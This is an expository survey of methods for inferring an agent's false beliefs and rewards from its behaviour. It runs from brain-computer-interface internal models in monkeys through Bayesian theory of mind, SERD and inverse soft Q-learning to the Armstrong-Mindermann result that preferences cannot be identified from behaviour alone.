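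Some of the improvement came from how the extracted model uses recent velocity. When the researchers removed this feature and compared single-step commands, the model still accounted for 54% of errors in monkey A and 46% in monkey C. Most of the mismatch is therefore in B̃, the monkey's belief about how its neural activity moves the cursor. Predicting across the delay mattered much less. Versions in which the monkey aimed from the last position it had seen gave similar errors, so the evidence for a forward model comes mainly from the timing experiments.

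The extracted models may also explain why users of these interfaces have trouble controlling speed. The cursor tended to move faster than the monkey apparently intended during slow movements and slower during fast ones. In one example, the active units pushed the cursor in similar directions according to the extracted model, but under the real mapping their pushes partly cancelled.

Any two imperfectly related measures of speed can give that pattern, because extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other. A comparison between phases of the trial is better evidence. While holding the cursor still before the target appeared, the monkeys intended to move it less than it actually moved, and in the middle of a reach they intended to move it faster than it did. The fitting procedure assumed nothing about speed, so neither result follows from its assumptions.

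### Following the belief through a change

Monkey A also took part in 36 sessions in which the researchers changed the mapping. They rotated the pushes of a quarter of the units by 90 degrees in five sessions, half the units by 60 degrees in 20, and all the units by 30 degrees in 11. On average, the monkey completed about 170 successful trials with the original mapping and 365 with the changed one. The researchers then restored the original mapping in 33 of these sessions.

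The researchers fitted a new model to each successive window of 48 trials. During the changed phase, the fitted model moved gradually towards the new mapping, and it moved back when the original mapping returned. It did not reach the true mapping in either phase. The 48-trial window would make even a sudden change look gradual, but the 2012 analysis compared two fixed mappings without using a window and also found gradual adaptation. The two results are probably not independent, since both papers refer to the same series of experiments.

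Before the change, however, the extracted model stayed much the same from trial to trial, although one might expect a monkey whose beliefs caused most of its errors to learn from them. Golub and colleagues suggest that errors were too rare at this stage to drive much change in a "good enough" model, and that longer practice with a single mapping might have removed the mismatch. Their data can't confirm this, because the monkeys used a newly calibrated mapping each day.

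### Belief, noise or poor calibration

The method assumes the monkey aims at the target, so finding that it did could be circular. To check this, the researchers fitted the model to some of the trials, then calculated the expected movements on the remaining trials without using the target's position. Those movements still pointed at the target.

They also shuffled the neural activity over time in a way that left the cursor's velocity unchanged. In the three-unit example, this would be like swapping spikes between units 2 and 3, which push the real cursor identically. Models fitted to the shuffled data no longer reduced the errors. The method had therefore been using real structure in the activity, rather than finding a mismatch in any data it was given.

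The reviewers for eLife raised harder objections, published with the replies in the decision letter for *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*. They asked whether the finding showed only that the experimenters had calibrated the interface badly. The extracted model is a rule for turning neural activity into movement, and it sends the cursor to the target more reliably than the rule the experimenters used. Golub and colleagues agreed that using it as the mapping might improve performance, but they did not test this. Even a successful test would leave the question open, because a better rule should help whether the monkey had misunderstood the old one or the experimenters had calibrated it poorly.

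Alternatively, the monkeys may have understood the mapping but had difficulty producing the activity it required. Golub and colleagues replied with a new analysis of the directions in which the monkeys had moved the cursor. The gaps between neighbouring directions were typically less than a quarter of a degree, so the monkeys could move the cursor in any direction. Some directions could still have been harder than others, which was part of the reviewers' concern.

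The reviewers also suggested that correlated noise could produce the result. If random changes in firing tend to occur together across neurons, some rules will cancel them better than others. A fitted rule could then look more accurate than the true mapping even if the monkey's belief were perfect. Golub and colleagues simulated monkeys with perfect beliefs by averaging the real activity for each of 32 directions and adding noise taken from the recordings. The true mapping fitted the simulated activity better than the extracted model did, the reverse of what they had found in the real data.

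That answer depends on how the simulation separated intention from noise. It sorted the recorded activity by the direction in which the activity moved the cursor, so an upward command that noise sent to the right counted as an intended movement to the right. The simulation may therefore have left out some of the noise the reviewers had in mind.

The result from changing the mapping is stronger evidence that the extracted model reflects something the monkey learned, because fixed limits on neural activity or fixed noise would not explain why the model moved towards each new mapping. It still doesn't establish how much of the 65% in ordinary use comes from belief, so it is safer to read that figure as a measure of how much better the fitted rule describes the monkey's aim.

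The method also does not settle the dispute over whether people adapt by changing a prediction or by changing their commands directly. B̃ would move towards the new mapping even if a monkey had only learned which activity to produce for each target. Golub and colleagues chose a forward model partly because it is easy to interpret, and they say their results do not rule out an inverse model.

### The cursor's path alone was not enough

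In a control that also matters well outside brain-computer interfaces, Golub and colleagues replaced the neural activity with the cursor's velocity and fitted the model again. The resulting errors were similar to the cursor's errors or larger, so the method could no longer detect the mismatch.

The first and last rows of the three-unit table show why. The cursor goes straight up in both, but the monkey expects a different movement in each. Only the neural record distinguishes the two cases. Because its only input is velocity, the fitted model can do little more than apply the same rotation and stretch to every real movement. During ordinary use, the monkeys' errors to either side of the target roughly balanced out, so there was no consistent rotation to find.

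An observer who saw only the cursor would probably conclude that the monkeys were accurate on average and somewhat random. The soft-optimal choice rule would make this mistake more likely, because it attributes variation to randomness unless another part of the model explains it. Allowing for false beliefs would not help if the observer's data contained no evidence of them.

Behaviour can still reveal a belief that distorts movements in a regular way, as it does in force-field after-effects. The 30-degree rotations in monkey A's sessions would also have been visible on the screen. But the extracted models used dozens of simultaneous measurements to explain a two-dimensional movement. A person using a joystick or keyboard provides far fewer measurements, so methods that rely on such data need the person's errors to vary systematically with the situation.

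### A goal taken as given

None of these studies estimated a reward. The fitting procedure treated the target's position as known. In the footbridge example, this would be like knowing how much the walker wants to avoid a fall and estimating how often they believe they would slip.

The procedure also assumed that the monkey aimed straight for the goal. Golub and colleagues considered this reasonable because the cursor moved roughly straight on average. They noted that the method could include other objectives, such as smoother movement, but saw no clear evidence that monkeys pursued them with these interfaces.

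The assumption matters most after a rotation, such as when the experimenters turn every unit's push 30 degrees clockwise. A monkey that understands the change and aims directly at the target can produce almost the same activity as one that still believes in the old mapping and aims 30 degrees anticlockwise of the target. Because the method assumes both monkeys are aiming at the target, its results would indicate that both had learned the new mapping.

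The second strategy is a serious possibility. *A motor cortical model of brain-machine interface learning, fast and slow*, by Menéndez, Hennig and colleagues, includes this kind of "re-aiming" in its explanation of how motor cortex learns to control an interface. Moullet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reaching in force fields. The experimenter chooses which target to reward, but the animal can still choose intermediate aims of its own.

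### What the monkey has a belief about

B̃ contains a separate expected push for every recorded unit, but Golub and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that the monkey probably did not know exactly which neurons moved the cursor. They proposed that the recorded activity reflects a simpler aiming command, and that the brain sends a copy of this command to its internal model. If so, B̃ is a statistical summary of what the monkey expects its commands to do.

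Later recordings fit this view. Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, trained two monkeys to move a cursor in three dimensions and then rotated its movement by 30 degrees for 300 trials. Activity changed to match the corrected command, both in neurons that drove the cursor and in neurons that did not. This included neurons in a parietal area during sessions when that area was disconnected from the cursor. If the monkeys had learned the effect of each controlling neuron separately, there would be little reason for the other neurons to change in the same way.

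The target disappeared before the monkeys could move, so Ferrea and colleagues could also examine the planning period. Activity during this period already reflected the corrected command, so the monkeys prepared the correction in advance instead of waiting to see an error. The result doesn't show whether they had learned the rotation or were re-aiming.

The study also supports the view that short-term learning works by reassociation, in which animals use existing patterns of activity for different movements. This may be another reason why monkey A's extracted model never fully matched the changed mapping. The monkey may have understood the new mapping better than its activity suggested, but lacked the patterns needed to use it fully.

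Researchers have continued to use internal model estimation as a tool. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (2018) examines changes in neural activity that do not affect the cursor. The study used the method to find which changes would have no effect under the animal's internal model, since that model might differ from the real mapping even when the animal controlled the cursor well.

The method is harder to apply outside the laboratory. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control* (2023) cites the 2013 paper as an example of inferring more than an agent's costs, but notes that linear dynamics and Gaussian noise describe many real situations poorly. Golub and colleagues could choose a linear mapping because they built the device. In their 2016 review, they left open whether the brain uses the same mechanisms to control a cursor and an arm.

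## The first joint estimates of beliefs and rewards, 2011–2016

Golub and colleagues knew what the monkeys wanted because they had chosen the targets, but someone watching a stranger has to infer both what the stranger wants and what the stranger believes. People make such guesses all the time, and cognitive scientists who wanted to explain how they do it developed an early method for estimating beliefs and rewards together.

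Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he tried anyway. Both explanations fit his walk, just as many pairs of p and C fitted the walker's choices at the footbridge.

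### A student looking for lunch

The experiment used short animations of a student leaving an office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears in the animation.

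Baker and colleagues modelled the student with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. The student starts with a probability for each thing that might be in the far spot and updates them by Bayes' rule when the spot comes into view. Each step gives a reward of −1, and eating gives a reward that depends on the truck. The student follows a soft-optimal choice rule.

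To infer rewards and beliefs from an observed path, the researchers considered seven possible rewards for each truck, from −20 to 100, and a similar grid of possible starting beliefs. They calculated how probable the observed path would be under each combination, then averaged the rewards and beliefs, giving more weight to combinations that made the path more probable.

A rough calculation shows what the averaging has to do. Suppose that looking behind the building adds ten steps, whatever the student finds there. Once the student has rejected the Lebanese truck, the best explanation for the detour is the hope of finding the Mexican one. Ignoring random error, that hope justifies the walk if

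p × (M − K) > 10,

where p is the probability the student gives to finding the Mexican truck, and M and K are the rewards from Mexican and Korean food. If p is 0.5, Mexican food need only be worth 20 more than Korean food. If p is 0.1, it must be worth 100 more. The path fits both, but few of the allowed rewards are that far apart, so the average favours a higher p. The model's estimate of the belief therefore depends partly on the range of rewards that the researchers allowed.

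### How well the model matched people's judgements

Sixteen people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched 78 animations. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had first expected to find in the far spot. Animations that stopped midway confused many of them, so the 2011 analysis used only the 54 that ran to the end. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a simpler model in which the student already knew where every truck was, and 0.61 and 0.39 for another in which the student had beliefs but never updated them.

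Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, reported that their model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, over 73 animations. The design and the description of the participants match those of the 2011 study, so this looks like a new analysis of the same data and not a replication. They also tested a rule that converted the direction of movement into ratings without using mental states. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77, but the desire ratings less well, at 0.62.

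The high correlation for desires is also weaker evidence for the model than it appears. The animations fell into seven broad types, such as "checks the far spot and returns", and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. The model matched the differences between types but not the small differences within them.

A second experiment in the 2017 paper gives stronger support. The researchers told 176 people recruited online which of three food carts the student preferred, but hid the carts. The participants then judged from the student's path where each cart was. Predictions from the same kind of model had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even though the researchers had not designed the model for this task.

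Both experiments compared the model with the guesses of human observers. The students were cartoon characters with no real beliefs, so the results show how people interpret behaviour but not whether their interpretations are correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others plan well even when they do not.

The model also represents only beliefs about where things are. The student can be wrong about the trucks, as Evans and colleagues' diner was about the noodle shop, but always knows the result of each step. In five of the animations, the student took the longer way round to check the far spot, which no combination of beliefs and desires in the model could justify. These five accounted for most of the model's largest errors in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out. A student who misjudged how quickly they could walk each route might do this, but the model could not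 represent that mistake.

### Learning from what people avoid

Robotics research first brought beliefs about how actions work into joint estimation. Herman (2020), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describes someone teaching a household robot to carry things to the couch. The person steers the robot around a carpet because it moves more slowly there. The robot has never been on the carpet. If it assumes that it moves equally fast everywhere, it will wrongly conclude that the person wants it to stay close to the walls or windows.

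Herman, Gindele and colleagues had proposed a solution in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. Their algorithm, SERD, treats the detour as evidence about what would happen on the carpet, since that may be why the demonstrator avoids it. The usual way to estimate dynamics, counting what happened after each action, gives little information about places that a skilled demonstrator avoids.

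SERD uses three sets of adjustable parameters: θ_R for the reward, θ_B for the believed dynamics and θ_T for the true dynamics. It looks for the values that make the whole record most probable, by maximising

log L = Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_R, θ_B) + log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ_T) ],

summed over every step of every demonstration. The first term measures how well the parameters explain the person's choices, which depend on the reward and the believed dynamics. The second measures how well they explain what happened next, which depends only on the true dynamics.

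The algorithm starts with dynamics estimated by counting and a first guess at the reward. It solves the soft Bellman equation for these values, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect log L, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that increases it, and repeats. The difficult part is the effect on the choices, because a change in the dynamics at one place alters the value of every state from which the person might reach it. For any parameter θ, the calculation is

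∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂θ − Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂θ

∂Q(s, a)/∂θ = ∂R(s, a)/∂θ + γ Σₛ′ [∂B(s′ | s, a)/∂θ] V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂θ

Under the first equation, a change makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than it raises the average value of the available actions. The second equation splits the change in value into three parts: the change in reward, the effect of the person expecting to end up in better or worse places, and the change in the value of later actions. The third part is why ∂Q appears on both sides.

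Herman and colleagues prove that applying the second equation repeatedly eventually gives the same answer from any starting point, because the discount factor γ shrinks the remaining error each time. This guarantees that each adjustment is in the correct direction, but the algorithm can still settle on parameters that are the best only among nearby values.

In the carpet example, a lower estimated speed on the carpet reduces the value of crossing it, which makes the person's detour more probable. SERD can therefore learn that the carpet is slow from data in which the robot never crosses it.

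### The assumption that links the two sets of dynamics

If θ_B and θ_T are separate, the two terms of log L share no parameters. The observed transitions then determine only the true dynamics, so the identification problem from the footbridge example remains.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so that θ_B = θ_T. The observer can then use both choices and transitions to estimate a single set of dynamics. This is the rational-expectations assumption again, except that the observer does not need to know the dynamics in advance.

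The test used a satellite image divided into a grid. A simulated traveller earned rewards for reaching a goal and for keeping to lighter ground, such as roads. On open ground, each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went to the left or right of the intended direction. In the forest, moves succeeded only 30% of the time, so the traveller had to choose between a short, unreliable route and a longer, safer one. SERD had to estimate two reward weights and 45 parameters for the dynamics.

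Herman and colleagues compared SERD with two methods that estimated the dynamics by counting and did not revise them. SERD recovered the dynamics more accurately and predicted new journeys better. Its advantage in prediction was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations, or with more than 12 when the researchers applied the learned rewards and dynamics to a different satellite image.

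These results support the claim that choices provide useful information about dynamics where few transitions have been observed. They do not show whether SERD can recover a false belief, because the simulated traveller had none and the algorithm could not represent one. Other researchers later tested a variant of SERD on false beliefs.

Herman also tried the method on human demonstrations. People steered a simulated robot through a crowded hallway, keeping to the right with the flow of pedestrians instead of taking the shorter diagonal route. Trained on up to 20 demonstrations, SERD predicted other demonstrations better than the competing methods did and forecast the robot's travel time much more accurately. The people may well have misjudged how the robot would move through the crowd, but the study did not test this. In the conclusion, Herman lists the possible gap between believed and true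 dynamics as something the work had not yet exploited.

### Two explanations for the same choice

Herman uses a simple example to show how a joint estimate can go wrong. A person in state 1 can choose action a or action b, and cannot return after reaching state 2. The person always chooses a, which leads to state 2 two times out of three, so the observer never sees what b does. Choosing a makes sense if the person wants to reach state 2 and b is less likely to lead there, or if they want to stay in state 1 and b is more likely to lead to state 2. The observer could therefore infer either goal, depending on what they assume about b.

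A standard method gave b a 50% chance of leading to state 2 because it had no data, and so always inferred that the person wanted to get there. In an informal survey, most people drew the same conclusion. Across 5,000 simulated sets of demonstrations, with random starting values for the reward, some runs of SERD found one explanation and some found the other. Herman considers this an advantage, since an expert can then choose between them, but anyone who ran the algorithm once would see only one.

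More data about the dynamics would settle that case but would not help with a false belief, as the footbridge shows. The walker who believes the slip rate is 0.05 and assigns a fall a penalty of 20 crosses the bridge on 88 of 100 evenings and falls on 35 of those crossings. The table gives the values that maximise log L under different assumptions.

| What the observer assumes | Estimated true slip rate | Estimated believed slip rate | Estimated cost of a fall | Predicted share of evenings on the bridge |
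|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief equals truth, cost unknown | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 88% |
| Belief equals truth, cost known to be 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 | 73% |
| Belief may differ, cost unknown | 0.40 | Any p with pC = 1 | Any C with pC = 1 | 88% |
| Belief may differ, cost known to be 20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 20 | 88% |

In the first row, the method explains the risky crossings by raising the reward for a fall from −20 to −2.5. This fits both the choices and the falls perfectly, so the observer cannot tell from the fit that the answer is wrong. In the second row, the reward is fixed, so the method distorts the dynamics instead, estimating a slip rate of about 0.10. This is neither the true rate nor the believed one, and it fits both the choices and the falls badly. Only the last row gives the correct answer, and it requires the observer to know the reward already.

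Such distortion also occurred in Herman's experiments, even when the simulated traveller knew the true dynamics. One variant of SERD, which assumed Boltzmann rationality instead of maximal causal entropy, predicted journeys on the first satellite image better than the competing methods did. However, it estimated the dynamics less accurately than they did and performed poorly on the second image. The variant had changed its estimate of the dynamics in the rarely visited forest to fit the traveller's choices more closely. A prior that limited the size of the reward weights and favoured more random dynamics corrected the problem.

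SERD penalized dynamics that differed from the values estimated by counting. On the human demonstrations, a stronger penalty always made the dynamics more accurate within the range Herman tested, but it improved the prediction of people's choices only when there were few demonstrations. Herman suggests that the people were not choosing quite as the model assumed. If so, some of the change in the estimated dynamics compensated for an error in the choice rule.

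Herman proposed a prior that penalises differences between the believed and true dynamics, but left it for future work. The prior would be a compromise between treating the two as equal and treating them as completely separate. Wei, Zeng and colleagues later built a method around a prior on how accurate the person's model is, in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

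## Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards, 2012–2018

The observer at the footbridge had to know how bad a fall would be for the walker in order to infer what slip rate the walker believed. Observers often know this kind of thing in classrooms and games, where somebody has set the goal. A teacher watching a student try to win a level knows what the student wants and is trying to find out what the student has misunderstood.

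Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, turned this kind of diagnosis into a calculation. They developed it further in a longer article, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015). They treat a misconception as a set of believed dynamics, draw up a list of candidates, and use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is:

P(B | actions) ∝ P(actions | B, R) × P(B)

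The prior, P(B), can give more weight to misconceptions common among students. To calculate P(actions | B, R), the researchers work out the long-run value Q of every action for a student who believes B and has the known reward R. They assume the student chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a higher β means the student picks the better action more consistently.

### Which button does what

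In the 2012 study, 25 people learned to fly a simulated spaceship by pressing buttons. Each button moved the ship a fixed distance, either in a random direction or usually in the same direction. People alternated between trying out buttons and planning flights, in which they entered a series of presses to take the ship to a given place. They could also record what they thought each button did, using drop-down menus. The researchers therefore had a separate report of the beliefs they were trying to infer, which the monkey experiments lacked.

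In 73% of flight plans, the belief the model rated most probable matched what people said they believed about the buttons they had used. Some mismatches were probably unavoidable, because different beliefs can lead to the same plan. If the ship has to go one step up and one step right, a learner who presses A and then B may think that A means up and B means right, or the reverse. If the ship has to go two steps up and one step right, pressing A twice and B once fits only the first belief. When several beliefs fitted the evidence, the model tended to give them similar probabilities. The 2015 article reports two laboratory experiments in which the model was about as accurate as human observers.

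Rafferty and colleagues also analysed data from 127 students at seven schools who played an educational game. In the game, students play a microbe and buy mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. Each candidate belief specified how many of each a student might think best. The inferred beliefs predicted students' scores on a later test. Scores were highest for students who seemed to favour moderate amounts, which makes sense because the microbe needs both but buying too many wastes resources. This evidence is weaker than the spaceship result, because a biology test does not show how many chloroplasts a student thought the microbe needed.

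Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, reports that feedback based on the inferred beliefs helped people learn more efficiently. It also describes a way to predict, before anyone plays, how much a game will reveal about its players' knowledge. In a concept-learning game, the best designs produced up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

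The method needs a list of candidate beliefs, and the list grows quickly. If a ship had four buttons and each could have any of five effects, there would be 625 combinations to evaluate. A drone pilot's belief about inertia can take any value on a continuous scale, so no list could contain every possibility.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues replaced the list with a model whose parameters an algorithm can adjust. They assumed that the reward is known and used the algorithm, which they called inverse soft Q-learning, to infer the believed dynamics. *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (2023) uses the same name for a different family of methods, which express an unknown reward through Q.

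The person performs n tasks with rewards R₁ to Rₙ. The algorithm fits a separate value function Qᵢ for each task, with parameters θᵢ, and a single model of the believed dynamics, B, with parameters φ. It tries to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

−Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log πᵢ(a | s),

where the inner sum covers every recorded choice in task i, and πᵢ comes from Qᵢ through the soft-optimal choice rule. Without a further condition, the algorithm could pick whatever values fitted the choices and learn nothing about beliefs. It therefore has to satisfy a constraint for every task, state and action:

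δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) × ( Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ) = 0

The quantity δᵢ is the soft Bellman error, the gap between the value the person seems to give an action and the value the action should have if they believe B.

The footbridge shows how the constraint turns choices into a belief. Let C be 20, and count the values of the road and of being home as zero. The walker's 88% preference for the bridge implies that Q(bridge) is about 2. If they believe the slip rate is p, the bridge should be worth 3 − 20p, so the error is

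δ = 2 − (3 − 20p) = 20p − 1.

The error is 7 at the true slip rate of p = 0.4 and zero at p = 0.05, which is what the walker believes the rate to be.

Satisfying every constraint exactly is difficult in larger problems, so Reddy and colleagues add the squared errors to the quantity they minimise:

−Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σₛ Σₐ δᵢ(s, a)²

This is called the penalty method, and ρ sets how heavily it penalizes an inconsistency. The algorithm adjusts the values and the belief together in small steps. SERD instead solves the soft Bellman equation again after each change to its parameters.

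The penalty lets the algorithm fit the data better by making its values less consistent. Suppose its model of the walker could not represent a slip rate below 0.1. With values consistent with a rate of 0.1, the walker would take the bridge on only 73% of evenings. With a small ρ, the algorithm could keep Q(bridge) near 2 and match the 88%, leaving an error of about 1. One reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues called the penalty method inefficient and unstable. Another said it would be clearer to describe the two terms as competing costs, since nothing guarantees that the errors can all reach zero.

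### When the state is continuous

A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm cannot check the error in every state. Reddy and colleagues use constraint sampling, which checks the error only in a random sample of states. They collect the sample by running a random policy in the real environment and recording the states it visits and the actions it takes. The choice of random policy matters, as one reviewer pointed out. If the policy seldom reaches the states where people make important decisions, the algorithm has few checks on the belief there.

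A second difficulty is that the sum over next states becomes an integral. Reddy and colleagues avoid the integral by assuming that the person expects a single result from each action. This assumption is reasonable for someone who is wrong about inertia, but it would not work for the walker on the footbridge, whose belief is a probability of falling. With a deterministic model, the walker would have to expect to fall either every time or never.

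### Why one task is not enough

Even when the reward is known, the algorithm can infer an absurd belief that fits the data very well. Suppose the experimenter observes a single task, such as steering to a target. The algorithm can then explain the person's behaviour by inferring that they believe the keys they favour lead straight to the target from anywhere, and that the other keys do not. The belief has to distinguish between keys because, under the soft-optimal rule, a person who thought every key led straight to the target would have no reason to prefer one.

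A second target helps because the believed effect of a key has to be the same in both tasks. For example, a person might start both tasks in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid, with the first target at the top of the next column to the right and the second at the bottom of that column. Suppose they press the same key first in both tasks. If they thought this key jumped to the first target, they would have little reason to press it in the second task, because it would leave them six squares from the second target instead of four. A belief that the key moves them one square to the right explains both choices.

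On a grid of 49 squares, a belief about where one key leads from one square consists of 48 independent probabilities. A single task provides only one soft Bellman equation containing them, and each new task adds another equation with the same probabilities.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, later proved a more general result about how much a person's or machine's choices reveal when the observer knows the goals. Their algorithm offers an agent pairs of alternative goals and uses its choices to work out which it is more likely to achieve. They mainly wanted to recover the true dynamics from a competent agent. They also show that if the agent is competent only by the standards of its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model. For an agent that plans perfectly, the error in a probability P is at most

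√( 2P(1 − P) / (n − 1) ),

where n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can pursue. With P = 0.05 and n = 50, the limit is 0.044, nearly as large as the probability itself, so beliefs about rare events can be hard to measure. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) takes up the question of which goals to use when the observer cares about one particular transition, such as slipping on the bridge.

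Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about its model. Their agents always choose the same way in the same situation, so an observer learns only which option the agents prefer. The footbridge calculation could extract a belief from a single kind of decision because the walker's choices vary. Taking the bridge 88% of the time shows how strongly the walker prefers it, but only if the soft-optimal rule correctly links frequency to value.

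### Guessing which action the person meant

Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that keeps the believed dynamics close to the real ones. It assumes that when a person takes action a, they expect the real effect of some action b, which may be a different one:

B(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s intends the effect that action b really has. Someone who has mixed up two keys might press "left" expecting the effect of "down", so f(down | s, left) would be 1. The algorithm learns f instead of B directly, which greatly reduces the number of beliefs it has to consider.

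This action-intent prior works well for mixed-up controls but excludes any belief that no combination of real actions could produce. For example, a pessimist at the footbridge might think they would fall eight times in ten. The bridge really causes a fall four times in ten and the road never does, so the prior doesn't allow a believed rate above four in ten. It also excludes the belief of a pilot who ignores inertia and expects the drone to stop at once, because no real command will make it do so.

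### Recovering beliefs planted by the researchers

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's believed dynamics, so Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated people whose beliefs they had chosen. The first test used a grid of 49 squares, with one possible task for each target square. One simulated person confused the four direction keys in the same way everywhere, and another confused them in different ways in different squares. Both chose well according to what they believed, and the researchers recorded 1,000 attempts at each training task.

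The algorithm's estimate of what each person expected to happen became more accurate with more tasks. It was also more accurate when the keys were mixed up in the same way on every square. The action-intent prior helped in that case, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from square to square.

The second test checked the approximations for continuous states. A simulated person used four keys to move a point toward a target inside a square. The keys changed the point's velocity, so it kept drifting after each press, but the person thought each press moved the point directly and that it would then stop. As a result, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the square. The algorithm recovered the person's belief, including the assumption that the point had no inertia. It did not use the action-intent prior, which would have ruled out the right answer.

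These tests show that the algorithm can find a false belief when its other assumptions are true. The simulated people followed the assumed choice rule, their beliefs never changed, and they made 49,000 attempts when all 49 tasks were used. One reviewer asked why someone who watched their keys do the wrong thing for a whole attempt would keep the same beliefs about what the keys do.

### Using the belief to learn a new reward

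The algorithm first estimates the believed dynamics, B, from tasks with known rewards. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then uses B in place of the true dynamics, T, to infer what the same person wants in a new task. Reddy and colleagues call demonstrations by someone with a false belief "misguided".

The researchers compared three methods on the grid, with keys mixed up in the same way everywhere. The first assumed that the person knew the true dynamics. The second was a variant of SERD that estimated the reward and the believed dynamics together, but dropped the assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that the person's beliefs are accurate. The third was the two-stage method. They scored each method by finding the best policy for the reward it had inferred and measuring how much of the true reward that policy collected.

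The method that assumed true dynamics failed to learn the reward. The SERD variant did better than random but much worse than the two-stage method, which learned accurate rewards. The two-stage method had extra information from tasks with known rewards, so the comparison reflects the value of that information as much as the difference between the algorithms. Reddy and colleagues note that inverse soft Q-learning can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct dynamics too difficult to learn.

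### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Reddy and colleagues explain the SERD variant's poor result using a theorem about a much wider problem, from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward paired with a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner covers everything that affects how the person pursues their aims, including their false beliefs. The observer sees the policy and has to infer the reward and planner that produced it.

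Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Someone who crosses the footbridge every evening might therefore want anything. They might like crossing it for its own sake and plan perfectly, or hate crossing it and always choose the worst available action. Watching them in other places doesn't help, because each explanation can account for whatever they do there.

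The observer cannot rule out the three strange explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that these three are among the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives also adds almost nothing to the program's length. They argue informally, without proof, that a realistic description of a person would probably be longer than the strange ones, because it would have to specify many particular biases. The measure also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which the simple operations they use have short programs.

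In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and think from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains the call when combined with the belief that goes with it.

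False beliefs about dynamics can reverse an inferred goal in the same way. A person who keeps pressing "right" in a corridor may want to reach the right end, or the left end if they think the keys are swapped. Requiring the person to plan sensibly rules out the walker who always does the worst thing, but not the person who is wrong about the keys.

### What a known reward adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be inferred from behaviour. When an experimenter sets a task and specifies its reward, the observer can make one such assumption, that the person is pursuing that reward during the task. If the experimenter asks the person in the corridor to go to the right-hand end and the person presses "left", they probably think the keys are swapped.

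Applying the answer to a new task also assumes that the choice rule is right and that the person has the same beliefs in both tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, state a more general form of the second assumption, that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different kinds of task.

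The choice rule matters even when the cost of a fall is known. Suppose the observer does not know how consistently the walker chooses, which Rafferty and colleagues represent by β. The odds on the bridge now give

β × (3 − 20p) = 2.

The believed slip rate is 0.05 if β is 1 and 0.10 if β is 2, and it approaches 0.15 as β grows. A second known task can separate these cases. If the experimenter doubles the saving from 3 to 6, the log odds rise to 5 for the walker with a β of 1 and to 8 for the walker with a β of 2.

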